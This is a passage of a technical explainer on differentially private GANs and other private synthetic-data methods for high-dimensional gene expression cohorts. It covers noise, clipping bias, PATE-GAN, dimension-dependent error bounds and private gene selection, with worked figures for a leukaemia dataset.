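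This ratio alone does not prove that training will fail, because it adds up the noise over all p directions. The noise in any single direction has standard deviation σC, regardless of p. If all 64 patients pull in the same direction, the signal along that direction is 64C and the noise is only about C. The noise vector is long because it has a modest component in each of many directions, nearly all at right angles to the signal. This noise does harm only to the extent that the discriminator's scores depend on those directions. Researchers call the number of directions that matter the effective dimension, and it can be far smaller than p.

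Some evidence supports the objection. In *Private GANs, Revisited*, Bie, Kamath and Zhang (2023) trained private GANs on MNIST, a set of 60,000 small images of handwritten digits, using discriminators with between 0.44 million and 3.86 million parameters and holding σ at 1 and B at 128. Across that range the ratio rises from about 5 to about 15, yet the results hardly differed, and the larger networks did slightly better if anything. But they varied only the width of the network. Every image had 784 pixels, so the discriminator's task stayed the same. Going from 958 genes to 20,000 also adds parameters, but for thousands of new genes that may have nothing to do with the disease, and the experiment did not test the effect of adding such inputs.

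### Small cohorts pay more per step

A patient's record affects only the steps whose batch includes it, and an attacker does not know which steps those are. A step on a random sample therefore uses roughly q times as much of the privacy budget as the same step on the whole dataset, where q is the fraction sampled. Privacy amplification by subsampling, as this effect is called, makes DP-SGD practical on large datasets. With B = 64, each batch contains 0.1% of MNIST's 60,000 images but 5.4% of the 1,181 people in the leukaemia data.

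The formula in Xie and colleagues gives an idea of what this costs:

$$\sigma=\frac{2q\sqrt{T\ln(1/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}.$$

They apply it to the few discriminator steps between two generator updates, but a guarantee for the whole training run requires T to be the total number of discriminator steps. The sampling rate q is about 51 times higher for the leukaemia cohort than for MNIST. To reach the same ε, the hospital must use 51 times as much noise, take 51² ≈ 2,600 times fewer steps, or combine smaller changes to both.

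At σ = 1, B = 128 and δ = 1/100,000, Bie and colleagues could take 450,000 discriminator steps before reaching ε = 10. By the scaling above, the leukaemia cohort with B = 64 would get roughly 700. Bie and colleagues trained their non-private GANs for 45,000 steps. To allow that many steps on 1,181 patients, σ would have to rise from 1 to around 8, which would raise the noise-to-signal ratio for 958 genes from 7.7 to about 60. These are rough estimates that exact accounting would change somewhat, and gene expression data may need fewer steps than images, but the gap is large.

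A larger batch does not solve the problem. If we substitute q = B/n into the formula, the noise on the averaged gradient is

$$\frac{\sigma}{B}=\frac{2\sqrt{T\ln(1/\delta)}}{n\,\varepsilon},$$

in units of C, and B has dropped out. Only the number of patients, the number of steps and the budget matter. Larger batches do help in practice, because the formula is too optimistic when σ is well below 1 and a larger batch allows a larger σ. But the best batch size that Bie and colleagues found at ε = 10 was 2,048, which is more people than the leukaemia cohort has.

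The hospital records in the original DPGAN paper are closer to gene expression data than digits are, at least in number of features. Xie and colleagues used the diagnoses of 46,520 intensive-care patients, coded as 1,071 yes-or-no features, with B = 500, so q was about 1.1%. As they added noise, the frequencies of individual diseases in the synthetic data drifted away from the real ones. They also trained classifiers to predict each disease from all the others, and the scores fell as the noise increased, though they judged the drop small.

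That judgement is probably too generous. As the noise increased, more synthetic columns had the same value for every patient, and logistic regression cannot learn from such a column, so those diseases dropped out of the comparison. The paper also counts the distortion of rare diseases as a benefit, because an insurer could not read off the true frequencies. Differential privacy does not guarantee that frequencies stay hidden, and the distortion makes the data less accurate for researchers. The cohort was also about 39 times as large as the leukaemia cohort.

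### Clipping pulls the average in the wrong direction

The random noise has a mean of zero, so much of it cancels over many steps, but the error from clipping does not. *Bias-Aware Minimisation* (2023) proves that all of the bias in the private gradient comes from clipping and none from the Gaussian noise.

Clipping can reverse the direction of an update. In a hypothetical dataset of 100 patients, 97 have a common disease and three have a rare one. For one parameter, the common patients each have a gradient of +0.1, and the rare patients each have a gradient of −10 because the discriminator still scores them as artificial. The true total is 9.7 − 30 = −20.3. Clipping at C = 1 reduces each rare patient's gradient to −1. The rare patients therefore lose most of their influence because the model fits them badly, the total becomes 9.7 − 3 = +6.7, and the parameter moves the wrong way.

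Raising C would reduce this bias but also increase the noise, whose standard deviation is σC. *Revisiting Gradient Clipping* (2023) proves that DP-SGD cannot avoid a bias term of min(s², s⁴/C²), where s measures how much gradients vary between records, even with smaller training steps.

*Understanding Gradient Clipping in Private SGD* (Chen, Wu and Hong, 2020) shows that clipping can prevent training from converging, but that the harm depends on how asymmetric the gradients are. If every patient's gradient is matched by another of equal size in the opposite direction, clipping shortens both equally and leaves their average unchanged. The gradients in the paper's experiments were close to symmetric, which helps explain why DP-SGD works despite clipping. The example suggests that clipping would do more harm in a cohort with a handful of rare cases.

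*DP-SGD with weight clipping* (2023) measured the clipping error directly on two tabular datasets. As training converged, the average clipped gradient shrank while the clipping error grew, and the model ended up at a point other than the true optimum. The paper proposes limiting the weights so that the gradients need no clipping, much as Xie and colleagues did in 2018. All four of these studies concern ordinary DP-SGD, where the loss function stays fixed. In a GAN, the generator keeps changing the discriminator's task, so the studies establish that the bias exists but not how much it contributes to a private GAN's utility loss.

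### A discriminator that can only guess

DP-SGD also causes a problem in GANs that it doesn't cause in ordinary classifiers. The generator improves only while the discriminator can tell real records from artificial ones, and DP-SGD slows the discriminator's learning while the generator trains at full speed.

Bie and colleagues measured the discriminator's accuracy on held-out real and artificial images just before each generator update. Without privacy, accuracy settled at about 60%. With noise, it fell to 50%, no better than guessing, at the start of training and never recovered. They then trained a GAN without noise for up to 3,000 generator steps, switched the noise on and continued training. The images got worse unless the discriminator got many extra steps, and the noise was clearly the cause because the GAN had been working before it was added.

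A weak discriminator also leads to mode collapse. In one run on images of digits, the output was best after 50,000 discriminator steps, at ε of about 2.85. By 150,000 steps, many of the 6s and 7s were slight variations of the same image, so the extra training had used more of the privacy budget and made the data worse. Xie and colleagues reported no mode collapse in DPGAN, but they used the Wasserstein loss and took five discriminator steps per generator step. If a GAN trained on patient records collapsed in this way, the records missing from its output could well be those of patients with rare diseases.

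### More discriminator steps recover much of the loss

Early private GANs took between one and five discriminator steps for each generator step. Bie and colleagues propose taking more, and they used 50, which gives the discriminator time to catch up. The total number of noisy steps stays the same, so this uses no extra privacy budget, but the generator gets fewer updates.

| MNIST images, δ = 1/100,000 | Accuracy on real images |
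|---|---|
| Classifier trained on real images | 99.2% |
| GAN without noise | 97.0% |
| Private GAN, 1 discriminator step per generator step, ε = 10 | 40.3% |
| The same with 50 steps | 93.0% |
| With larger batches and an adaptive schedule as well | 95.1% |
| Best earlier private GAN in the literature, ε = 10 | 80.9% |

Reducing the noise alone did not match the benefit of more discriminator steps. With one discriminator step per generator step, the best choice of σ reached only 57.5% accuracy. Too many steps also hurt, and at 200 the generator got too few updates before the privacy budget ran out. Without privacy, taking ten steps instead of one reduced accuracy from 97.0% to 91.3%, so the extra steps compensate for the noise rather than improve GAN training in general. The adaptive schedule starts at one step and increases the number whenever the discriminator's accuracy on generated images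 drops too low. Checking this accuracy uses no privacy budget.

At ε of about 1, the best accuracy was 81.3%. The gap to the non-private GAN was larger on pictures of clothing than on digits. On clothing, the private GAN reached 74.7% at ε of about 9, compared with 79.5% for the non-private GAN. The method recovers much, but not all, of the loss.

This may not carry over well to a hospital's gene expression data. If 1,181 patients allow about 700 discriminator steps at σ = 1, then taking 50 steps per generator update leaves only 14 generator updates. A larger σ would allow more updates, but each would rely on a noisier discriminator. The best settings also came from a search over many combinations of noise, batch size and step ratio, and a hospital that ran such a search on its patients' data would use up part of its privacy budget.

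### Noise at the border between the networks

The hospital only has to publish the generator, not the discriminator. *G-PATE* (2019) therefore adds noise only to the information that passes from the discriminators to the generator. A 2020 method called GS-WGAN does the same in a form closer to DP-SGD. The trainer splits the records into separate groups and trains one discriminator on each, without noise and for as long as necessary. At each generator update, the trainer picks a discriminator at random, clips the gradient it passes to the generator, and adds noise. With 1,500 discriminators, a given patient can influence only about one update in 1,500, so subsampling keeps the privacy loss from each update small.

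GS-WGAN's developers had tested it on images. In *Empirical evaluation of amplifying privacy by subsampling for GANs*, Nieminen, Pahikkala and Airola (2023) tried it on the medical records of 70,000 people, with 12 features such as age, weight and blood pressure. The task was to predict cardiovascular disease. They scored classifiers by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random person with the disease above a random person without it, so guessing scores 0.5. Classifiers trained on real data scored 0.795.

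| Discriminators | ε | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| GAN without noise | none | 0.788 |
| 1,500 | 6.45 | 0.717 |
| 1,000 | 14.7 | 0.687 |
| 750 | 13.9 | 0.715 |
| 500 | 34.8 | 0.717 |
| 250 | 63.0 | 0.752 |

More discriminators gave a better trade-off between privacy and utility. With 1,500 of them, the GAN matched the score of the 500-discriminator version at less than a fifth of the ε. But the synthetic records were badly distorted. The correlation between height and weight was 0.38 in the real data and −0.32 in the synthetic data at ε = 6.45, so taller synthetic people tended to weigh less. The correlation between the two blood pressure readings fell from 0.64 to zero. Features with few positive cases, such as alcohol use, often lost some of them.

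The scores are probably a little optimistic, since Nieminen and colleagues picked the best of 40 saved versions of each generator by its result on the real test patients. They also used one dataset and one training run per setting. In the thesis behind the study, *Differentially private synthetic tabular data generation with a generative adversarial network*, Nieminen (2022) asks whether judging synthetic data by classification accuracy produces data that suits only that task, which is a reasonable worry given the results.

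Splitting the patients among discriminators also requires a large cohort. Dividing 70,000 people into 1,500 groups leaves about 47 in each. The leukaemia cohort has fewer than 1,500 patients, and even with 250 groups, each discriminator would train on data from fewer than five people.

### PATE-GAN replaces noisy gradients with noisy votes

PATE-GAN, published in 2019, avoids DP-SGD altogether. It builds on *Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles* (PATE), a method for training classifiers that *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (2016) introduced. Ganev, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024), in *The Elusive Pursuit of Reproducing PATE-GAN*, describe how it works:

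1. Split the patients into k separate groups and train a "teacher" discriminator on each, without noise.
2. Have the generator produce artificial records.
3. Let each teacher classify each of these records as real or fake, and count the votes.
4. Add random noise to the two counts, and label the record with whichever is larger.
5. Train a "student" discriminator on the artificial records and their noisy labels.
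6. Train the generator against the student.

Each patient belongs to one group, so their record can change only one teacher's vote. The student is never trained on real data, so both it and the generator are private by post-processing. The noise follows a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a normal distribution.

The noise no longer depends on the number of parameters, since each vote has only two counts, but its effect depends heavily on the number of teachers. If the hospital trains ten teachers on the leukaemia data and uses ε = 10 for 1,000 votes, the sharper composition theorem allows each vote an ε of about 0.05. One patient can change both counts by one, so the noise on each count needs a scale of about 2/0.05 = 40 votes. Even if all ten teachers agree, the noise will reverse the result about 44% of the time. With the batch size of 64 and five student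 steps per generator step in the original PATE-GAN paper, the 1,000 votes would last for only about three generator updates. PATE's own accounting assigns a smaller privacy loss to lopsided votes, but that helps only when the margin is much larger than the noise.

The combined votes of a thousand teachers who agreed would far exceed noise of that size, but each teacher would have only about one patient. The PATE-GAN paper used one teacher per 1,000 records, and by that rule the leukaemia cohort would have a single teacher, leaving no votes to combine. Ten teachers would have 118 patients each, about four of them with any of the three rare leukaemias. Because the cohort has only 12 cases of acute lymphocytic leukaemia, a given teacher has a 28% chance of having none, and it would then have no real example with which to recognise a realistic artificial one. The 2016 paper that introduced PATE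 includes the condition that the number of teachers must not be too large for the dataset and the difficulty of the task.

Researchers disagree about which approach is better. *Synthetic Tabular Data* reports that PATE-GAN always outperforms DPGAN, probably because it avoids DP-SGD. But on images, Bie and colleagues found that plain DP-SGD beat PATE-GAN, G-PATE and GS-WGAN on every measure they used once the discriminator had enough steps. Earlier comparisons may therefore have used a badly tuned DPGAN. However, Ganev and colleagues cite several benchmarks in which PATE-GAN was among the best for classification on tables with many columns, although they could not reproduce its original scores with any of six public implementations.

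### What followed

Private GANs have since lost ground to other methods. For images, a private diffusion model from 2022 reached 97.3% on MNIST at ε = 10, compared with 95.1% for the improved GAN. For tables, *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a guide written mostly by Google researchers, concludes that marginal-based methods such as Private-PGM still dominate.

*PATE-TabTransGAN* (2026), a private GAN for tables, keeps the voting teachers but replaces the student with a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. The rationale is that PATE-GAN's simpler student treats columns as nearly independent and may miss the relationships between them. The paper compares the new model with PATE-GAN, DPGAN and a third private GAN on four common tabular datasets. *PrAda-GAN* (2025) combines a private GAN with a Bayesian network, a graph of which columns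 depend on which. Its real test datasets have 8 to 20 columns and 8,192 to 22,784 records, or at least 400 records per column, compared with 1.2 in the leukaemia data even after the cut to 958 genes.

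## Three meanings of dimension and how each raises the cost

Researchers often put the poor results on gene expression data down to its high dimension, but the word can refer to three different quantities:

- The number of features, d, is how many things the hospital measured about each patient. The reduced leukaemia data have 958.
- The number of trained parameters, p, is how many weights DP-SGD adjusts. The 256-unit first layer in the previous section's example has 245,248 of them for 958 genes.
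- The effective dimension is the number of directions in which the patients, or the gradients, really vary. Fifty genes that always rise and fall together are fifty features but only one direction.

The remedy depends on which kind of dimension causes the utility loss. If the network has too many parameters, the hospital can use a smaller network, but if the data have too many features, it has to release fewer genes.

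The usual argument is that high dimension hurts private GANs by enlarging the discriminator. Every extra gene adds weights, and DP-SGD adds noise to every weight, so the total noise grows. Training with more noise makes the discriminator's feedback to the generator less useful, and the synthetic data get worse.

Extra genes add weights, at least in the fully connected networks that people use for tables. Each gene adds 256 in the example above. Image networks mostly avoid this by sliding the same small filters across the whole picture, but genes have no natural order that would let a network do the same. The total noise also grows, in proportion to √p. It is less certain that this makes the synthetic data worse, since the extra noise may fall in directions that do not matter.

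### The worst case for parameters

The best theoretical support for that step comes from Bassily, Smith and Thakurta (2014), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization*. They studied convex problems, where the loss is bowl-shaped and has no false minima. They confined the parameters to a region one unit across and assumed that no record's gradient is longer than 1. For every (ε, δ)-private algorithm with δ well below 1/n, they proved that there is a dataset on which the average loss exceeds the best possible loss by at least roughly

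$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{\sqrt p}{n\varepsilon}\right).$$

An excess of 1 is as bad as any choice of parameters could be.

In the hard example, each record is a list of p numbers, all equal to 1/√p or −1/√p, and the best parameters point in the same direction as the average record. To find that direction, an algorithm has to estimate p averages. One person can shift the list of averages by at most 2/n, so the Gaussian mechanism adds noise of about 1/(nε) to each average, and the p errors together have a length of about √p/(nε). The average record is built to have about the same length, so the noise hides its direction. The proof shows that no other private algorithm can do substantially better.

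With 1,181 patients and ε = 1, the formula gives 0.42 for 958 genes (245,248 weights) and 1.9 for 20,000 genes (5.12 million weights), where the bound reaches its maximum of 1. These figures omit constant factors, so comparing them is more informative than either value alone. Bassily and colleagues also showed that noisy gradient descent achieves the bound up to logarithmic factors, so a better training algorithm could not substantially improve the worst case.

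However, a discriminator's loss is not convex, and a real cohort may not resemble the worst possible dataset. The theorem shows that high dimension can reduce utility this much, but not that it does in a particular GAN.

### When extra parameters do little harm

Large language models are an apparent counterexample. Researchers have privately fine-tuned models with millions of weights and lost little accuracy, and larger models have often done better than smaller ones. Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?*, offer an explanation based on effective dimension. Let G_k be the most that can be left of the average gradient after we remove its k most important directions. If G_k shrinks at least as fast as G₀/k^c for some c above ½, the excess loss of DP-SGD on a convex problem is at most about

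$$G_0 D\left(\frac{\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)}}{\varepsilon n}\right)^{2c/(1+2c)},$$

where G₀ is the length of the longest gradient and D is the distance from the starting point to the best parameters. The number of parameters does not appear. This does not contradict the earlier lower bound, which concerns parameters confined to a fixed region. Li and colleagues let them move freely.

They tested the idea on an artificial problem with 10,000 records at ε = 2, in which DP-SGD had to find a central point. Only the first ten features carried information, and the rest were zero in every record. When the loss gave all features equal weight, the error grew as they added empty features, because the noise pushed the estimate away from zero along each one and the loss penalised every such error. When the loss gave later features less and less weight, the error levelled off. Gene expression data probably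 resemble the equal-weight case more closely, at least at the start of training, because researchers usually rescale all genes to the same spread.

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned about 7 million weights of a language model to classify sentence sentiment at ε = 8. The model reached about 90% accuracy, compared with 92% without privacy. They repeated the training but kept only the part of each average gradient in the 100 most important directions, while still adding noise to all 7 million weights. The accuracy was as good as before, so nearly all the useful signal lay in those directions.

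If a discriminator's gradients were this concentrated, √p in the worst-case formula would in effect become √100, and the formula's value for the 958-gene network would fall by a factor of about 50. But the language model had already learned from a large amount of public text, and it had at least 60,000 training examples, around 50 times as many as the leukaemia cohort. Li and colleagues point out that image networks of similar size lose much more accuracy when trained privately from scratch, as a GAN for patient data normally would be. They also acknowledge that their experiments do not fully validate the condition on G_k. None of this work measured the gradients of a GAN trained on gene expression.

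*Privacy for Free in the Overparameterized Regime* (2024) describes another case in which extra parameters are harmless. It analyses a random features model, a network that keeps its first layer at random starting values and trains only the output weights. If the network is large enough, and n is much larger than d but much smaller than d^1.5, the test error added by privacy shrinks towards zero, even under strict guarantees. This happens because a number of records proportional to d is enough to learn the task, and the remaining records can make up for the error that privacy would otherwise add.

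With 958 genes, the number of patients would have to be well above 958 and well below about 29,700. The leukaemia cohort has 1,181 patients, only 223 more than the number of genes. With 20,000 genes, the hospital would need far more than 20,000 patients. So even where extra parameters don't reduce utility, the number of features still determines how many patients the hospital needs.

### A private GAN with a best size

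The clearest evidence that a larger network can hurt a GAN comes from Schwabedal, Michel and Riontino (2020), in *Differentially Private Generation of Small Images*. They trained a Wasserstein GAN on MNIST's handwritten digits and varied its capacity, the number of filters in the discriminator's first layer. Each later layer had twice as many filters as the one before, and the generator mirrored the discriminator, so both networks grew together. They measured quality by the inception score, which ranges from 1 to 10 for ten digits and is high when a classifier recognises each image clearly and the images cover all the digits. Real training images scored 9.73, and the best GAN trained without noise scored 8.51.

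With noise, the score peaked at a capacity of 32. Without noise, small networks still did worse, but large ones did not. Schwabedal and colleagues suspect that clipping causes the drop in larger networks. A larger network has longer gradients, so clipping has to shrink them more to reach the same fixed length.

This closely resembles the argument about √p. Their clipping length was shorter than the individual gradients, so every image's gradient was cut to the same length regardless of the network's size, while the noise grew longer with each added weight. Their optimiser, Adam, may have made this worse because it divides each weight's update by the typical size of that weight's gradient, so a weight whose gradient is almost entirely noise still moves about as far as the others.

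In the same experiments, the best score was about 7.2 for any noise multiplier σ below 0.9, but only about 3 at σ = 1.0. If there is a threshold in the signal-to-noise ratio, a larger network could cross it even with the same privacy settings. Schwabedal and colleagues expected this to become a major obstacle on more complex images.

Bie and colleagues later found no such penalty on the same digits, but they kept the generator at 2.27 million parameters, while Schwabedal and colleagues changed both networks at once. The penalty in the 2020 study may also partly reflect a discriminator that took too few steps per generator step. On balance, adding parameters seems to reduce utility on images by a real but manageable amount. Neither study increased the number of features.

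### What any private method loses as features multiply

More features also make the task harder even without a neural network, because the synthetic data must match more properties of the real data. Suppose the hospital wants its synthetic records to give accurate answers to every reasonable question, including ones nobody has thought of. A common way to make this precise is to consider all Lipschitz queries. A query assigns a number to each record, such as a risk score, and averages these numbers over the dataset. It is Lipschitz if the numbers for two records never differ by more than the distance between the records. The largest error over all these queries is the Wasserstein distance between the real and synthetic data, which a Wasserstein GAN is trained to reduce.

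*Private measures, random walks, and synthetic data* (2022) gives a private method for this problem whose dependence on n is optimal. Leaving out constants and logarithms, its error for two or more features is

$$(\varepsilon n)^{-1/d}.$$

We can see where this comes from by trying to publish the data as a grid. Scale each gene so that its values run from 0 to 1, and cut each range into m equal parts. With d genes there are m^d cells, and the hospital publishes a noisy count for each one. The noise on a count is about 1/ε patients, so once there are more than about εn cells, the average cell holds fewer patients than the noise. Setting m^d = εn gives cells of width (εn)^(−1/d), and nobody can place a synthetic patient more precisely than the width of a cell. For 1,000 patients and ε = 1:

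| Features | Error | Increase in patients needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.03 | 4 times |
| 10 | 0.50 | 1,024 times |
| 958 | 0.99 | about 10²⁸⁸ times |

If the distance between two patients is their largest difference on any one gene, no error can exceed 1. A generator that set every gene to the middle of its range, without using the patient data, would have an error of at most 0.5. Taken literally, the guarantee is already useless at ten features, though this comparison is rough because the guarantee omits constants. He (2026) notes in *Intrinsic-Dimensional Wasserstein Guarantees for Private Synthetic Measures* that useful accuracy requires d to be at most about the logarithm of n, which is roughly 7 for 1,000 patients and 14 for a million.

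Privacy may not cause the whole problem. *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Generalized Moment Matching* (Ding, He and Zhu, 2026) cites a similar rate for ordinary sampling. With d ≥ 3 features, a random sample of m records can be about m^(−1/d) away from the distribution it came from. A second group of 1,000 real patients from the same hospital could therefore fail the test about as badly as private synthetic data. The standard is too strict for thousands of features, but it is unclear whether an easier one would still be useful to a hospital.

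### Smoother questions and simpler data

Many of the questions researchers ask are much better behaved than an arbitrary Lipschitz query. Averages, correlations and the scores of a logistic regression all change smoothly as the expression of a gene changes. Ding, He and Zhu (2026), in *Minimax optimal differentially private synthetic data for smooth queries*, considered queries whose derivatives up to order k are all at most 1 in size. For a fixed number of features, they found a method with error of about

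$$n^{-\min(1,\,k/d)}$$

and proved that no private method can have a better exponent. At k = 1 this is the old rate. With ten genes and k = 5, the formula gives 0.03 for 1,000 patients instead of 0.50. Once k exceeds d, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and further smoothness does not help.

For 958 genes, though, k = 5 gives 0.96, barely better than 0.99. An exponent of one half would require k = 479. The theorem also requires the number of patients, after an adjustment for ε and δ, to be at least (ck)^d when k is below d, where c is a constant above 1. For k = 5, that means more than 9.7 million patients for ten genes and more than 10⁶⁶⁹ for 958. The guarantee is useful only when d is small compared with the logarithm of n, the same restriction as before, so extra smoothness improves the exponent in a few dimensions but doesn't help with thousands of features.

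The moment-matching paper that Ding, He and Zhu published in October 2026 has rates that look much better. One is for the sliced Wasserstein distance, which projects the records onto many lines and averages the distances along them. The error is about (nε)^(−(d+1)/2d), and at 958 features the exponent is almost exactly one half, which would give an error of 0.03 for the hospital. The paper proves a similar rate for questions that a small two-layer neural network can compute. This matters for GANs because a discriminator is such a network, and GAN training may only be able to enforce a standard weaker than full Wasserstein distance.

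However, these rates hold for a fixed number of features as the number of patients grows. The constants may increase with d in ways the formula does not show, so the 0.03 is not a prediction for 958 genes. The computing time may also increase with d.

Another option is to restrict each query to a few genes. He reports a rate of about (εn)^(−1/s) for Lipschitz queries that each depend on only s features, which is 0.03 for pairs of genes. This works for checking whether two particular genes rise together, but a diagnostic classifier typically combines hundreds of genes in one score.

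The data may also have fewer effective dimensions than columns. In He's result, the effective dimension s replaces the number of features, as long as s is above 2. The method repeatedly halves the space of possible records, but divides a region further only if a noisy count indicates that it contains enough people. Empty regions therefore stay coarse, and the privacy budget goes to regions that contain patients. The error then shrinks roughly as (εn)^(−1/s), which for s = 3 would be 0.1 instead of 0.99.

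Gene expression plausibly has some structure of this kind. If 958 landmark genes are enough to infer the rest, the full set cannot vary in 20,000 independent ways. But the landmark genes stand in for the others, so there is probably less redundancy among them. The bound from He also includes a factor of d^1.5, which is about 29,700 for 958 genes, while the distance between any two patients is at most 31. The bound therefore guarantees nothing for 1,000 patients, even if the effective dimension is very low. It still helps explain why methods that adapt to the data can do better than the worst case.

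### Short lists of questions

A hospital that can say in advance what its data must get right is in a much better position. Ghazi, Guzmán and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed-Parameter Tractability of Private Synthetic Data Generation*, consider yes-or-no features and a finite list of questions, each asking what share of people have some property. For a short list of Q questions, the best achievable worst error is, up to a constant,

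$$\frac{\sqrt{Q\ln(1/\delta)}}{n\varepsilon}.$$

Suppose the hospital asks one question per gene, such as what share of patients have high expression. For 1,000 patients, ε = 1 and δ = 1/100,000, the formula gives an error of about 0.11 for 958 genes and 0.48 for 20,000. If the hospital also asks about every pair of the 958 genes, there are 458,403 pairs and the error is 2.3, which is larger than the whole range of a share, 0 to 1. Ghazi and colleagues give another formula, suited to small datasets, in which the error grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions, but it also gives about 2 here.

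Preserving pairs is also computationally hard. Ullman and Vadhan proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no reasonably fast private algorithm can produce synthetic records that keep all two-way marginals approximately right for every possible dataset. The proof does not rule out success on a particular cohort or cover smaller sets of pairs. Ghazi and colleagues show that the computing time depends on how complex the overlaps between questions are. If every question pairs one gene with the diagnosis, the overlaps form a star with the diagnosis at the center, and the calculation is easy.

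### More genes, noisier counts

Private-PGM uses such a star in the leukaemia experiments. A further table for the diagnosis itself brings the total to 2d + 1 marginals. Filienko and colleagues varied the number of genes while holding the budget at ε = 10. They drew the smaller sets at random from the reduced gene lists of the same four cohorts. The table compares 200 genes with those full lists of 958 to 1,000.

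| Cohort | Accuracy, 200 genes | Accuracy, full list | Gene recovery, 200 genes | Gene recovery, full list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia | 0.928 | 0.916 | 0.567 | 0.516 |
| AML subtypes | 0.693 | 0.705 | 0.582 | 0.534 |
| Breast cancer | 0.838 | 0.830 | 0.778 | 0.673 |
| Ten cancer types | 0.932 | 0.958 | 0.924 | 0.858 |

Synthetic-to-real accuracy stayed roughly level, while gene recovery fell by five to ten percentage points in every cohort. Filienko and colleagues also ran two encrypted versions of the method, designed for hospitals that want to pool data without showing it to each other. Recovery fell in all four cohorts in both versions, so the pattern is unlikely to come from chance in one set of runs. For leukaemia and breast cancer, most of the fall came between 200 genes and the next size tested, 500 to 600 genes.

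They attribute the fall to spreading a fixed privacy budget over more genes. Each patient appears once in every table, so with d genes the sensitivity of all the tables together is √(2d + 1), and the noise on each count must grow in proportion. By a rough calculation with standard accounting, the noise has a standard deviation of about 11 patients per count with 200 genes and 25 with 958. The leukaemia training set has only about ten patients with each rare leukaemia, or two or three per expression quartile. Noise of 11 patients is already larger than those counts, which helps explain why gene recovery was poor even with 200 genes. The largest class, mixed leukaemia, has about 125 patients per quartile and can tolerate noise of 25 much better.

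The same calculation suggests why accuracy barely changed. A classifier adds up evidence from many genes. If all genes are equally informative, the total signal grows in proportion to d. The noise per gene grows as √d, and adding up d independent errors multiplies it by another √d, so the total noise also grows in proportion to d and the signal-to-noise ratio stays the same. Gene recovery judges each gene separately, so no averaging offsets the extra noise.

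The cancellation depends on the extra genes being as informative as the first 200, which random selection ensures on average. It would fail if a few genes held most of the information and the rest only used up the privacy budget. It is also unclear how much of the lost recovery is due to noise, because Filienko and colleagues did not report a run without noise at each size. The sweep stops at 1,000 genes. At 20,000, the same calculation gives noise of more than 110 patients on every count, almost as many as the mixed class has in each quartile.

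Filienko and colleagues did not test a GAN, and extra genes would affect a GAN differently. *Graphical vs. Deep Generative Models* (2023) explains that marginal-based methods divide their privacy budget among a chosen set of tables, while a private Wasserstein GAN divides it among the steps of DP-SGD. In a GAN, an extra gene takes no budget away from the others and leaves the noise on each weight unchanged, but it adds another 256 noisy weights to the discriminator's first layer. If the gene is unrelated to the disease, those weights add noise to every score without adding signal.

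## Few decisive genes among thousands, and variants carried by few people

Classifiers kept their accuracy as Filienko and colleagues added genes because the added genes were, on average, as informative as the ones already there. Many medical questions depend on only a few genes. A patient's response to a drug might depend on ten genes out of 20,000, and the other 19,990 would then carry no information about it. Those ten genes are decisive, because nobody can answer the question well without them. Informative patients can also be rare. Five of a hospital's 1,000 patients might carry an inherited variant that causes their disease, and only those five records would show what the variant does.

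Privacy noise harms the data both when only a few genes among thousands matter and when few people carry a variant. The hospital can avoid much of the noise from irrelevant genes by asking a narrower question. No similar fix works when a variant has too few carriers, because differential privacy is designed to hide what a handful of people contribute.

### Publishing an average for every gene

A private GAN is too complicated to analyse exactly, but a much simpler release shows the problem. Suppose a hospital with n = 1,000 patients scales each gene so that its values run from 0 to 1, then publishes the average of each of d genes with ε = 1 and δ = 1/100,000. One patient can change each gene's total by at most 1, so the sensitivity of the whole list of totals is √d. By the classical rule for the Gaussian mechanism, the noise on each average has a standard deviation of

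$$\frac{\sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{n\varepsilon}\approx\frac{4.84\sqrt d}{n\varepsilon}.$$

If the hospital already knows which ten genes matter and publishes only those, the noise on each is 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is negligible. With 958 genes, the noise on each is 0.15, and with 20,000 it is 0.69, larger than most differences a gene could show. Before noise is added, the ten decisive genes have the same values in all three releases, and they become harder to see only because the hospital publishes other genes alongside them.

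Now suppose that nobody knows in advance which ten genes are decisive. In this cohort those ten average 0.8, while every other gene averages 0.5. If a researcher receives the noisy averages of all 20,000 genes and picks the ten highest, the chance of finding even one decisive gene is about 2%. With 958 genes, the same method finds about three of the ten.

Steinke and Ullman (2017) note in *Tight Lower Bounds for Differentially Private Selection* that no differentially private algorithm, whether or not it uses the Gaussian mechanism, can give a useful estimate of all d averages unless the number of patients is at least roughly √d.

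### Choosing the genes first

The hospital can do much better if it uses the privacy budget to find the ten genes and publishes nothing about the rest. The standard tool is the exponential mechanism, which picks an item at random but strongly favours items with high scores. If S_j is the total of gene j over all patients, the mechanism picks each gene with probability

$$\Pr[\text{pick gene } j]=\frac{e^{\varepsilon_0 S_j/2}}{\sum_i e^{\varepsilon_0 S_i/2}}.$$

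Adding or removing one patient changes each total by at most 1, so it changes the numerator and the denominator each by a factor of at most e^(ε₀/2). The probability of picking any given gene therefore changes by a factor of at most e^ε₀, so the pick satisfies differential privacy with budget ε₀. To get ten genes, the hospital repeats the procedure ten times, leaving out the genes it has already picked.

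The mechanism typically picks a gene whose average is at most about 2 ln(d)/(nε₀) below the best. This gap grows only with the logarithm of the number of genes. For 20,000 genes and ten picks at ε₀ = 0.1 each (ε = 1 in total), it is about 0.2.

| Genes to consider | Noise on each average if the hospital publishes all of them | Typical error of picking ten |
|---|---|---|
| 958 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| 20,000 | 0.69 | 0.20 |
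| 500,000 | 3.4 | 0.26 |

The figures for 958 genes are similar, but the noise figure is for a typical gene, and the largest random error among all 958 will be more than three times as big. Selecting the genes with the highest noisy averages will therefore mostly select genes with large random errors.

Selection also leaves some of the privacy budget for publishing the averages. If the hospital uses ε = 0.8 for ten picks and the remaining 0.2 to publish the ten averages, each decisive gene in the example above is about 163,000 times as likely as each ordinary gene to be the next pick. On average the hospital finds 9.7 of the ten decisive genes, and the noise on the published averages is 0.08, small compared with the gap of 0.3 between decisive and ordinary genes. Under the same total budget, the general release almost never found any decisive genes.

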